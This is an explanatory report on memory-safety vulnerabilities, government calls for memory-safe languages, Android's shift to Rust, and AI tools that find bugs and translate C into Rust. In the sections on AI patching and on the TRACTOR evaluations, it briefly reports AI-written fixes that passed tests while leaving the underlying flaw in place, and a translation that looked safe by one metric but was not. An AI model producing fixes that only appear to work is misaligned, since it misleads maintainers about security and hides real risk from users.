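# Memory-safe languages and AI code translation as a long-run defence against cyberattack

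## Memory-safety bugs and the government roadmaps for ending them

A memory-safety bug is an error that lets a program read, write or free memory it should not. Programs written in C and C++, two old and widely used languages, are prone to these bugs because the programmer has to manage memory. An attacker who finds one can often steal data or run their own code on the victim's machine. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and Java block these errors by default, either in the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) or in the runtime (the support code that runs alongside the program).

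Most operating systems and web browsers still depend heavily on C and C++. Since 2022 government security agencies, chiefly the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), have urged manufacturers to move to memory-safe languages. The cost of rewriting old code has always been an obstacle, but AI has now made translation much cheaper. The software industry may therefore be able to permanently eliminate memory-safety bugs, which attackers often exploit.

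### An eight-byte buffer

In his 2026 keynote *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Dan Wallach uses a C program of about a dozen lines to explain the problem. Wallach works at DARPA, the US military's research agency, whose TRACTOR program aims to translate C into Rust automatically.

The C program checks a password. It copies whatever the user typed into an eight-byte buffer, a reserved stretch of memory. A separate variable, `success`, starts at zero, and the program sets it to one if the copied text matches the correct password, `s3cr8tpw`. At the end, the program prints a welcome if `success` is not zero.

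The fault lies in the copying. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero byte, and the standard copying function, `strcpy`, keeps going until it meets that byte, with no regard to the size of the destination. Suppose the compiler has placed `success` directly after the buffer in memory. Any input too long for the buffer then spills into `success`:

| Input | What lands in the buffer | What happens to `success` | Result |
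|---|---|---|---|
| `hello` | the word and its zero byte | stays zero | no welcome |
| `s3cr8tpw` | all eight characters | receives the final zero byte, then the program sets it to one | welcome |
| `AAAAAAAAA` (nine letters) | the first eight letters | receives the ninth letter, which is not zero | welcome |

In the last case, the comparison correctly fails and the program never sets the flag, but the overflow has made the flag nonzero, so the attacker gets in without the password. Even the correct password overruns the buffer by one byte, but this does no harm because that byte is zero. Such a bug can remain in a program for years because ordinary use gives no sign of it.

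Wallach asked Google's Gemini model to translate the program into safe, simple Rust. The Rust version keeps the input in a string that grows to fit it, so there is no eight-byte limit to overrun. It also exits quietly when the user supplies no password, where the C version would most likely crash. Gemini dropped the `success` flag as well, but the program would still be protected if it had kept the flag and a fixed array of eight bytes, because Rust checks each position against the array's length and halts the program before it can write a ninth byte.

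A spatial error is a read or write outside the bounds of a buffer. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023) compares it to asking for item 11, or item -1, from a list of ten. Reading out of bounds can do as much harm as writing out of bounds. The 2014 Heartbleed bug in the encryption library OpenSSL let an attacker overstate a message's length and receive whatever lay beyond the message in memory.

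Temporal errors are mistakes in the timing of memory use. After one part of a program finishes with a piece of memory and frees it, another part may reuse it. If the first part has kept the old address and uses it again (a use after free), it can read or change the other part's data. An attacker who can choose that data can often control what the program does next. Freeing the same memory twice is also a temporal error, and can corrupt the program's records of which memory is in use.

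Rust prevents temporal errors through ownership. Each piece of data has exactly one owner, and the program frees the memory when that owner goes out of scope, so nothing frees it twice. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, but the compiler's borrow checker rejects the program before it runs if a borrowed reference could outlive the owner. Go and Java instead use a garbage collector, which frees memory only once nothing refers to it. Garbage collection can cause hard-to-predict pauses, which is a large part of why Rust, rather than Java, is the usual candidate to replace C in operating systems and small devices.

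Some programs must do things that the compiler cannot verify as safe. A hardware driver may have to write to a fixed address, for example, and a Rust program that calls a C library relies on code that the Rust compiler does not check. For these cases, Rust provides the keyword `unsafe`, which marks blocks where the programmer, not the compiler, must guarantee memory safety. Code in these blocks, called unsafe Rust, may follow a raw address or call a C function with no proof that the result is valid. The marking helps reviewers find the code that needs checking, but a mistake in an unsafe block or a C library can still corrupt memory that the surrounding safe code relies on.

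There are other bugs that no language can prevent. Wallach's password program contains the correct password in its source code, where anyone with a copy can find it, and the Rust translation keeps this flaw. *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), from CISA and the FBI, lists such hardcoded credentials as a dangerous practice in their own right. Wallach adds injection attacks, in which a program runs an attacker's data as commands, and attacks such as Spectre that exploit the processor's timing. A program in safe Rust also halts if it tries to unwrap a missing value, and a halt of that kind led to an outage at the network company Cloudflare in November 2025.

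### What the 70 percent figure measures

Advocates of memory-safe languages often say that memory-safety bugs make up 70 percent of all vulnerabilities. CISA and its partners trace the number to a few very large codebases. Memory-safety bugs were about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft catalogued between 2006 and 2018, and about the same share in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. In an analysis at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, 32 of 34 serious bugs were memory-safety bugs. Google's Project Zero, a team that studies flaws attackers exploit before a fix exists, found a share of 67 percent for 2021. The agencies have since also cited Apple's iOS 12, where the share was two-thirds, according to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*

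This evidence is not representative of software in general. Operating systems and browsers contain millions of lines of C and C++ and have to handle untrusted data at high speed. An online shop written in Java or Python will have few memory-safety bugs of its own, and most of its weaknesses will be of other kinds.

The share of reported vulnerabilities that are memory-safety bugs also doesn't show what share of break-ins they cause. CISA's review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025 found that most compromises came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known flaws (Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). Memory-safety failures were one of several recurring kinds of error behind real-world exploitation, alongside injection, poor input checking, broken access control and path traversal (tricking a program into opening files it should not).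 Memory-safety bugs matter more in attacks by skilled attackers. Project Zero's figure covers only flaws that were new to defenders, and Google data cited by ITPro show that memory-safety bugs were behind three-quarters of the exploits seen in actual use. Eliminating these bugs would therefore probably most benefit phones, browsers and operating systems that face skilled attackers, and would help a badly configured web application much less.

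### What the agencies asked for

CISA, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* in December 2023. It starts with decades of partial remedies. Manufacturers trained their programmers and fuzzed their products, feeding them masses of odd input to see what made them crash. They also randomised the layout of memory so that attackers could not predict it, and confined risky components to sandboxes with few privileges. The agencies say these measures help and advise companies to keep them for code that has to stay in C or C++. But attackers have found ways around each of the defences meant to contain bugs, and no testing tool finds every bug.

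The agencies therefore asked every software manufacturer to publish a roadmap, a public plan for eliminating memory-safety vulnerabilities from its products. It should contain:

- phases with dates and outcomes, such as a trial component in the new language and a search for the most dangerous unsafe code
- a date after which the company will write new code only in a memory-safe language
- a plan for training developers and fitting the language into the company's tools
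- a plan for outside libraries in C and C++, many of them open source
- regular progress updates, perhaps quarterly or twice a year
- a commitment to label every vulnerability the company discloses with its type of error, so that outsiders can tell memory-safety bugs from the rest

The date for new code probably matters most in the long run. Once a company stops adding unsafe code, the number of memory-safety bugs it can have stops growing. Google had already taken this approach with Android, and memory-safety bugs there fell substantially.

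The agencies suggest that a company adopt memory-safe languages in stages, beginning with small new projects and then moving to code that handles user input, secret keys or network connections. A team replacing an old component can run both versions side by side and retire the old one when their outputs consistently agree. The agencies also want the chief executive or another business leader to sign the roadmap, because they see memory safety as a matter of business strategy and budgets as much as engineering.

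Such plans would have to cover a large amount of code. For *Exploring Memory Safety in Critical Open Source Projects* (2024), CISA, the FBI and their Australian and Canadian partners used an automatic tool to count the lines of code in each language in 172 projects from a list of critical open-source software. They found some memory-unsafe code in 90 of the projects, or 52 percent. Of the roughly 315 million lines, 55 percent were in memory-unsafe languages, mainly C and C++.

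The second percentage is inflated because the list includes four close variants of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each variant has more than 20 million unsafe lines. Counting the kernel once lowers the unsafe share to about 43 percent. That still leaves some 100 million unsafe lines, most of them in a small share of the projects. The median project has 25 unsafe lines, while Chromium has almost 18 million. Translating a few dozen projects would cover most of the unsafe code, at least on this list.

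Projects written in memory-safe languages can still depend on unsafe code. CISA and its partners traced the dependencies of three such projects. Home Assistant, a home-automation system in Python, had no unsafe code of its own but drew in about 44,000 lines through its dependencies. The agencies could not do this for all 172 projects and doubt that a complete analysis is feasible. Their counts also include test code that attackers never encounter, and they treat all Rust as safe, including unsafe blocks. A project with no unsafe lines in the table may still be insecure. Log4j, a Java logging library, has none, but the agencies cite a vulnerability in it as an example of a bug that did serious harm and was not a memory-safety bug.

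CISA and the FBI attached a deadline to the request in October 2024. Their *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024), addressed to companies whose software supports critical infrastructure, called it dangerous to start a new product line in C or C++ where a memory-safe alternative was readily available, or to have no roadmap for existing products by January 1, 2026. The second version, of January 2025, asks for the roadmap "by the end of 2025". Both versions limit the roadmap to priority components, such as code that faces the network or performs encryption, and exempt products whose support ends before 2030.

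The deadline is not binding. CISA and the FBI describe their guidance as voluntary and write that it "imposes no requirement" to avoid the practices it lists, so a company that ignored the date faced no penalty under it.

In June 2025, the NSA and CISA issued new guidance that kept the goal but put more weight on practicality. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls memory-safe languages "the most comprehensive mitigation" available, though the agencies now ask organisations to consider whether switching is practical for them. NSA (2025) explains that adoption does not require a complete rewrite. Companies can add safe code to an old codebase piece by piece through interoperability, which lets code in two languages call each other inside one program. The guidance also covers ways to make C and C++ safer when switching is not feasible.

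It is hard to tell which companies have published a roadmap. As of May 2026, CISA had issued no tally of those that met the date. Several companies, including Cloudflare and the security firm Fortinet, had mentioned memory-safety roadmaps in progress reports on a separate CISA pledge to build safer products. Hundreds of companies have signed that pledge, but it too is voluntary, and signing it does not show that a company has a memory-safety plan.

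By late 2026 the policy remained advisory, and the agency behind it was weaker. CISA's August 2026 review again urged manufacturers to eliminate common classes of vulnerability and to publish roadmaps for the rest, though Zorz observes that too many vendors have moved too slowly after years of such urging. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency issued the plan in October while still recovering from major workforce cuts. Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who had led CISA's campaign for safer products, have since started their own software safety organisation, according to *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

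Moving code into the safe part of a memory-safe language removes the whole class of memory-safety bugs, including those nobody has found yet, whereas a patch removes a single bug after somebody has found it. This long-run case for changing languages does not depend on any deadline.

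## How Android's memory-safety bugs fell without a mass rewrite

Around 2019, Google's Android team began shifting new code to memory-safe languages. It left most of the old C and C++ code in place and only fixed bugs in it. Most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024, but the yearly number of memory-safety vulnerabilities had fallen by more than 80 percent.

Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert explained the fall in a 2024 post on Google's security blog. They argue that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and that people gradually find and fix those in older code. A company that writes its new code in a safe language can therefore sharply reduce its total number of vulnerabilities without rewriting the old code.

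### How bugs decay

Suppose developers are equally likely to find and fix any given bug in any given year, however long it has been there. The number of bugs left then shrinks by the same proportion each year, as a radioactive substance does. The share that remains after *t* years is

exp(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the mean vulnerability lifetime, the average time from a vulnerability's entry into the code to its fix. Half the bugs are gone after 0.69 × *T*.

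Lifetimes in Android and Chromium correspond to a *T* of about 2.5 years. Five-year-old code then has exp(−2), or 13.5 percent, of its original bugs left, a 7.4-fold drop. Vander Stoep and Rebert also give a more cautious estimate of a 3.4-fold drop over five years, based on a study of open-source software. That implies a *T* of 5 / ln 3.4, or about 4.1 years.

| Age of the code | Bugs left if *T* = 2.5 years | Bugs left if *T* = 4.1 years |
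|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 78% |
| 5 years | 13.5% | 30% |
| 10 years | 1.8% | 9% |
| 20 years | 0.03% | 0.8% |

The number of hidden bugs can fall even while the amount of unsafe code grows. Suppose a team adds 100 memory-safety bugs a year and *T* is 2.5 years. The number of hidden bugs settles at 250, because at that level the team also fixes 100 a year. If the team then moves most new work to Rust and adds only 20 bugs a year, the number drops to about 77 after five years and eventually to 50. It falls even though the team still writes some C and C++, because the team fixes bugs faster than it adds them.

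Google's simulation applies the same principle, with numbers similar to Android's. It assumes that the codebase doubles every six years, *T* is 2.5 years, and new code moves to memory-safe languages over ten years, slowly at first and fastest in the middle. By the final year, the codebase has more unsafe code than at the start but far fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) examined 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Chromium. It estimated when more than 5,400 vulnerabilities had entered the code by tracing the lines near each fix back through the project's history. An estimate for a single bug could be years off, but the errors mostly cancelled out in averages. In a test on 1,171 bugs of known origin, the average estimated lifetime was 117 days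 too long.

The bugs' mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years. The mean ranged from about two years in Chromium to almost nine in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. An exponential curve fitted all but the longest-lived 2 percent of the bugs. In the three largest projects, memory-safety bugs lasted about as long as other kinds, so it's reasonable to apply the formula to them.

The formula treats *T* as fixed, but the average age of the bugs developers fixed rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it more likely that developers were still adding bugs at least as fast as they fixed them than that they were catching up with a backlog of old ones. If *T* keeps rising as code ages, the number of old bugs will fall more slowly than the table suggests.

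Other evidence supports the view that code gets safer with age. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed the operating system OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine. Both became less vulnerable, although their current developers did not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones.

### The numbers since 2019

Google counts the vulnerabilities listed in Android's security bulletins, including serious ones that outside researchers report for a reward. The security company ThreatDown gives the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities as 223 in 2019 and 85 in 2022. The number rose slightly in 2023, when Google received unusually many reports. Google projected 36 for 2024, based on the 27 counted by September.

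Memory-safety bugs made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024. The share fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025, according to *Rust in Android*, published that November (Vander Stoep, 2025).

Google does not appear to have published the share of Android vulnerabilities that were memory-safety bugs in 2026. The totals for all kinds of vulnerability vary too much from month to month to be a substitute. Google patched 25 in October (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*). It fixed 216 in the November bulletin and disclosed another 85 with a quarterly release on December 1 (The Hacker News, 2026, *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws*). Memory-safety bugs have not disappeared. One of the 85 is an out-of-bounds write in a video decoder, which could let a remote attacker run code on a phone without any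 action by its user.

### How much of the fall came from the new languages

These numbers alone are not enough to establish what caused the fall, because there is no version of Android whose developers kept writing everything in C++ to compare against. Google was also making its existing C and C++ code safer during the same years. Vander Stoep and Rebert acknowledge that the results were better than their simulation predicted and suggest this work as a possible reason.

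The decay formula gives a rough idea of how much the hardening work may have mattered. If *T* was 2.5 years, the bugs behind the 223 reports in 2019 would still have led to about 30 reports in 2024. The projected total for 2024 was 36, which leaves six for all the C and C++ written in between. That seems low, since Google's own developers added far more C++ than Rust to Android from 2020 to 2022 and didn't add as much Rust as C++ until 2024. If *T* was 4.1 years, the old bugs alone would have led to about 66 reports, more than the projected total. Either 2019 was an unusually bad year or something besides the change of language removed many bugs. The hardening work probably deserves a substantial part of the credit.

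The falling share also overstates the improvement, because other kinds of bugs became more common. The 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 were 76 percent of the total, so there were about 70 others that year, and the same calculation gives about 114 others in 2024. If the number of other bugs had stayed at 70, the memory-safety share would have fallen to 34 percent instead of 24. The growth in other bugs doesn't affect the 84 percent drop in the count of memory-safety bugs, but Vander Stoep reports only the share for 2025, so it could account for some of the latest fall.

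### One near-miss in five million lines

Android had about 5 million lines of Rust by late 2025, and Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines, and Vander Stoep describes the difference as a more than 1,000-fold reduction.

The one case was a buffer overflow in the unsafe Rust of CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes images. Google caught it before any public release, but still gave it an official vulnerability number (CVE-2025-48530) so that the patch would get priority.

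Attackers could not have exploited the bug on most phones. Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which no program may touch. An overflow that reaches one crashes the program before it can corrupt anything. The crash also helped Google notice the bug, but the crash report did not make clear that an overflow had caused it, which slowed the investigation. Google has since fixed the reporting and is working with phone makers to make Scudo mandatory, since not every Android device uses it.

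A single case is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If such bugs occur at random, finding one in 5 million lines is consistent with a true rate between about 0.005 and 1.1 per million lines (a 95 percent interval). Even the top of that range is about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

The age of the code also biases the estimate, because bugs in Rust have had less time to surface. But with a *T* of 2.5 years, developers should already have found more than half the bugs in two-year-old code, so correcting for age would only about double the estimate. The correction would be larger if researchers search Rust code less thoroughly because they expect to find little there.

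About 4 percent of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as buggy as C++, they would contain around 200 vulnerabilities. They seem much safer than that, and Vander Stoep suggests this is because most of Rust's checks still apply inside an unsafe block, programmers can wrap the block in a small safe interface, and reviewers examine it more carefully.

More searching will probably push the estimate up. Bae (2026) reports in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* that Microsoft researchers used AI to find memory-safety bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries. Some of these bugs let entirely safe code trigger undefined behaviour, where the language no longer guarantees what the program will do. A great many Rust programs rely on these libraries, so a bug there matters more than the libraries' share of lines of code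 would suggest.

Google also found that the switch did not slow its developers down. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, all by Android platform developers, many of whom write both languages. Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions and spent about 25 percent less time in code review. Among medium and large changes, developers rolled back Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes.

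This comparison is also observational. A team may choose Rust for a new, self-contained component and stay with C++ when changing a complicated old one, which would make Rust look better than it is. Even so, the figures are evidence against the worry that safer code necessarily takes more work to write, at least once a team has learned the language.

### Bugs that nobody had found

The most serious challenge to the decay argument is that a bug's lifetime can be measured only after someone finds it. If a program has 100 bugs that ordinary testing can find and 100 that it cannot, developers will fix the first 100 at the expected rate, and their lifetimes will form an exponential curve. The other 100 will be missing from the data, so the old code will look much safer than it is.

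Alexopoulos and colleagues raise this objection and reply that people probably don't search old code very differently from even older code. But their fuzzing results give some reason to doubt this. They expected modern fuzzers, which came into wide use around 2016, to find a burst of very old bugs in Linux, after which the average lifetime of bugs would drop. They didn't see this pattern. Researchers kept finding old bugs as their tools improved, even in parts of the kernel that others had already fuzzed heavily.

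AI models have since found bugs that had survived years of fuzzing and human review. On November 30, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) described a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, the software that starts a machine before its operating system loads. An attacker could send a malformed message to a server starting up over a network, corrupt its memory and take control. The faulty code dated from April 2008. Maintainers had revised it four times since, auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*.

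Another AI system took less than four hours to find four flaws in EPICS, control software for particle accelerators and other large experiments. The flaws were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old, according to a security consultant in *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026). EPICS is written in C and C++, but some of the four may not be memory-safety bugs.

The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, had spent years fuzzing and checking its million lines of code, and had fixed the bugs that OpenAI's tools found early in 2026. He then received 372 more reports from Anthropic's scanner and found no false alarms among them (pancake, 2026, *Myths in R2Land*).

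A few very old bugs are consistent with exponential decay. With a *T* of 4.1 years, about 1 percent of bugs should survive for 18 years, so a project that has had thousands of bugs will have some that old. Four very old flaws in EPICS are harder to reconcile with such a short lifetime. They probably survived because few people had ever searched EPICS for security flaws. Bugs disappear because people look for them, so the age of the code alone is no reason to expect Android's rate of decay in obscure software. A count of AI-found bugs by the age of the code would be a much better test than individual discoveries.

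Vander Stoep and Rebert conclude that rewriting code brings less benefit the older the code is, and that Google need not replace all its unsafe code. AI could strengthen this conclusion for software with active maintainers. If AI cut *T* from 2.5 years to one, less than 1 percent of today's bugs would remain after five years, leaving few for a rewrite to remove. But this works only if maintainers fix the bugs that AI finds. Attackers can also search with AI, and a bug that was safe in practice because nobody could find it becomes dangerous once many people can. Google's AI found the EDK II flaw independently of Anthropic's, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), so an attacker might have found it too.

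### The backlog of fixes

So far, finding has run well ahead of fixing in much open-source software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives outside researchers and companies access to its models to look for vulnerabilities of all kinds, not only memory-safety bugs. By November 2, 2026 it had produced 37,966 findings, as Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported for Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 of these. Without duplicates and withdrawn reports, 5,276 remained:

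- 217 that the ledger marked as fixed
- 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but that had no recorded fix
- 193 that it had not yet reported

Only about 4 percent of the confirmed vulnerabilities had a recorded fix. The gap between findings and fixes was widening, as Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

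The ledger makes the situation look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it leaves out what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. It evidently misses some open-source fixes too, because one Firefox release in April contained 271 fixes for bugs that Anthropic's Mythos model had found, more than the ledger's total. According to pancake, that work took over 100 developers about two months, whereas he maintains radare2 alone as a hobby.

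Checking the reports takes much of the time. By October, Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The reports vary in quality. Poireault writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of them and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

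AI can write the patches too, with mixed results. OpenAI said in November that its model had found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*). But Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave six complex vulnerabilities to two models from earlier in 2026, and the models seldom produced a complete fix (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). They often closed only some of the routes to the bug, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Newer models may do better, and these six vulnerabilities were harder than most.

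The period between discovering a flaw and fixing it is risky. Booth (2026) reports in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* that details of an AI-discovered flaw in PHP, a language that many websites run on, leaked while researchers were still rushing to patch it, and attempted attacks surged. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, moved to a faster, two-week update cycle because AI was finding so many bugs.

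In the decay formula, a vulnerability's lifetime ends when the fix enters the code, but users are not protected until they install the patch. The EDK II fix could take months to reach servers, and laboratories that run EPICS may go years without updating because an update means stopping experiments.

The case for rewriting old code is therefore strongest where the code handles untrusted data and either fixes arrive slowly or few people look for bugs. Unlike a patch, a rewrite doesn't require anyone to find the bug first, although it too has to reach users. Google already rewrites some old code on this basis. It has replaced Chromium's C and C++ parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON data with Rust versions, and its *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images.

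## How AI translates C into Rust and how the result is checked

Before language models, a team could translate a C program into Rust with a rule-based tool or by hand. Wallach compares the two methods on a tiny C program that prints "Hello" and the name the user types after the command.

The rule-based tool, c2rust, replaces each piece of C with its nearest Rust counterpart. It turns three lines of C into more than 30 lines of Rust, much of it unsafe. The new code still passes the name as a raw address and calls C's printing function. It also keeps the original's bugs, so it crashes if the user gives no name. Wallach's hand-written version is a few lines long, contains no unsafe code and prints an empty name instead of crashing. It is idiomatic, meaning it reads like the work of a skilled Rust programmer. But rewriting a large program by hand is slow, because somebody has to understand all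 of the C first.

A language model can write idiomatic Rust in seconds, but the result often doesn't work. In *Agentic C to Rust translation*, Schesch and Ernst (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 one attempt at each of 210 mostly small programs, with no chance to compile or test its code. It translated 154 correctly, compared with 204 for c2rust, though most of c2rust's output was unsafe.

### The translation pipeline

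AI translators therefore put the model through a series of steps. Systems differ in the details, and some leave steps out.

Many translation systems begin by mapping which functions and data types depend on which others, so that the model can translate the most basic ones first. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this planning helps. When the agent received a 1,212-line pattern-matching program in a single prompt, it translated only 64 percent of the functions. With a dependency map and a planned outline of the Rust code, it translated all of them, although the result still failed some tests. A map prevents omissions but doesn't specify exactly how each function should behave.

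The system also has to work out which part of the program owns each piece of memory, which a C pointer doesn't record. The compiler usually rejects safe Rust that gets ownership wrong, but code that uses raw pointers in unsafe Rust can compile with the mistake still in it.

The model then writes the Rust, compiles it, reads the error messages and tries again. When Schesch and Ernst changed their own system, ACTOR, by removing the instruction to keep fixing errors, it passed 249 of 338 test cases, down from 319. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a stricter version of this loop, in which a line at the top of each translated file makes the compiler reject any unsafe code. But code can compile even if a function is empty, and Farrukh and colleagues found translations that compiled and passed their tests with functions missing.

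Tests can catch code that compiles but gives wrong answers. ACTOR writes its own tests, which call the C and Rust versions with the same inputs and compare the results. On SPHINCS+, a digital-signature program with 128 possible configurations, ACTOR got 36 configurations right without this step and all 128 with it. Signature code suits the method because almost any mistake corrupts the whole output. In other programs, a model's tests tend to cover the cases it already accounted for when it wrote the translation.

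Differential fuzzing runs the original C program and its Rust translation on many generated inputs and compares their behaviour. It can reach cases that nobody thought to test, but only if the generator produces them. One team reported that its Rust version of the compression program Zopfli had passed a million random inputs, all at least ten characters long. Hassnain (2026) tried an empty input in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, and the Rust version produced no output, while the C version produced a valid compressed file.

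Finally, people or other AI agents review the code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes giving AI reviewers only the changed code and telling them to assume it was wrong. The reviewers caught new Rust code that passed an object to a C library and then freed it while the library was still using it. The compiler had accepted this because it doesn't check C code. Some regressions in the same project still got through review.

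### Checks that passed wrong translations

Most published success rates come from a system's own checks. Hassnain surveyed 34 AI translators and found only one whose developers had tested their check on translations they knew to be wrong. For the 11 systems that had released both the C and the Rust in runnable form, Hassnain ran the two versions on new inputs and compared every output. All 11 had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations, roughly one in eight of the translations tested. Of these defects, 93 caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs.

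The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of these, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the fault. In one system's translation of `tail`, a command that prints the end of a file, a request for the last three bytes printed the last three lines. Another system used a model checker, a tool that tries to prove a property for all inputs within set limits. The checker's setup never reached the line that compared the two programs, so the checker passed a function that returned 9 where the C returned 15. In a third system, a test for a poker program printed that it had failed but exited with the success code, and the check looked only at the exit code.

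These failures come mostly from poor coverage, and better checks could fix many of them. One system's fuzzer had rejected every faulty file that Hassnain found, but its developers released the rejected versions by mistake.

Several of the 11 systems date from 2024 and used much weaker models than today's. But ACTOR is from 2026, and Hassnain found defects in 36 of the 149 ACTOR translations tested. Twenty-six of the defective translations had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. About half the defects involved reading numbers. For example, C's standard functions accept a number with a space in front of it, while the usual Rust function rejects it.

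Hassnain probably missed some defects. To check how well the new tests find bugs, Hassnain planted some in working code, and the tests caught between 20 and 91 percent of them, depending on the system. Wrong output from safe Rust isn't a memory-safety bug, but it gives maintainers a good reason to keep the C version.

### What counts as equivalent

Functional equivalence means the old and new programs behave the same on every input that matters. For most old code, nobody has written down which inputs those are. Wallach points out that legacy code often lacks good tests and asks what equivalence means when the code itself is the only specification.

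Undefined behaviour, such as writing past the end of an array, makes it harder to define a correct translation. C guarantees nothing about the result, but a particular compiler often does the same thing every time, and users may come to rely on it. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the correct output as whatever the compiled C program produces on the test machine, though its automatic scoring skips tests with known undefined behaviour. Hassnain instead accepts any Rust result on inputs that trigger undefined behaviour.

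Perfect equivalence would also defeat the purpose of the translation, because a Rust version that removes a buffer overflow has to behave differently on the inputs that trigger it. It could stop with an error or carry on in some new way. Okhravi and colleagues consider a silent change the worst option, even worse than keeping the undefined behaviour, because users may not notice it. They don't think any option is clearly best.

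Ordinary bugs raise a similar problem. ACTOR's instructions for libraries require it to reproduce the C program's bugs exactly, but it still failed some tests because its Rust version processed a whole input where the C version stopped at the first zero byte. Schesch and Ernst consider the Rust behaviour arguably better, but another program might depend on the C behaviour. Differences between the languages' standard libraries can also change results. Farrukh and colleagues' system replaced C's `pow` function, which calculates at double precision, with a single-precision Rust function that gives slightly different answers.

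A formal proof could cover every input, including those that no test tries. Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* describes a team from four universities that received $5 million from DARPA to combine language models with formal verification. The researchers are building mathematical models of C and Rust so that their tools can certify a translation. Somebody still has to decide which behaviour of the C program the translation must preserve.

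### DARPA's TRACTOR program

The university team is part of TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a program DARPA announced in July 2024 in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All*. DARPA wants the translations to have the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's work. In the announcement, Wallach said that chatbots' translations were often very good, but not always.

Six teams began work in June 2025. Some rely mainly on machine learning and others on the analysis of programming languages. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a mixture of the two, in which AI rewrites the code in small steps and conventional program analysis guides and checks each step.

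MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the teams' tools on batteries of small C programs and on a few larger projects. Its researchers took some of the programs from real software and wrote others to test difficult features of C. The teams see some of the programs six months in advance, and the rest stay hidden. The laboratory considers correctness first, followed by safety, speed and idiomatic style. By September 2026 it had released two batteries and three larger projects.

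The safety of translated code is difficult to measure. A library that C programs call needs some unsafe code where the two languages meet, ideally a thin wrapper around safe functions. Okhravi and colleagues found that one team's tool had written a safe function and then an unsafe wrapper that did all of the function's work itself instead of calling it. Counting safe functions would have made that translation look much safer than it was.

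In the first evaluation, which used 150 small programs, the six teams passed 82 percent on average, according to Farrukh and colleagues. The best team passed 98.7 percent and the worst 48 percent. Wallach thought it was too early to name a winner.

A real library proved much harder to translate. The TRACTOR team tried six translators on libgit2, which lets programs work with the Git version-control system, and reported that only one came close to a correct result. Schesch and Ernst, who relay the team's report, built that translator, ACTOR. The other five failures suggest that scores on small programs do little to predict results on large ones.

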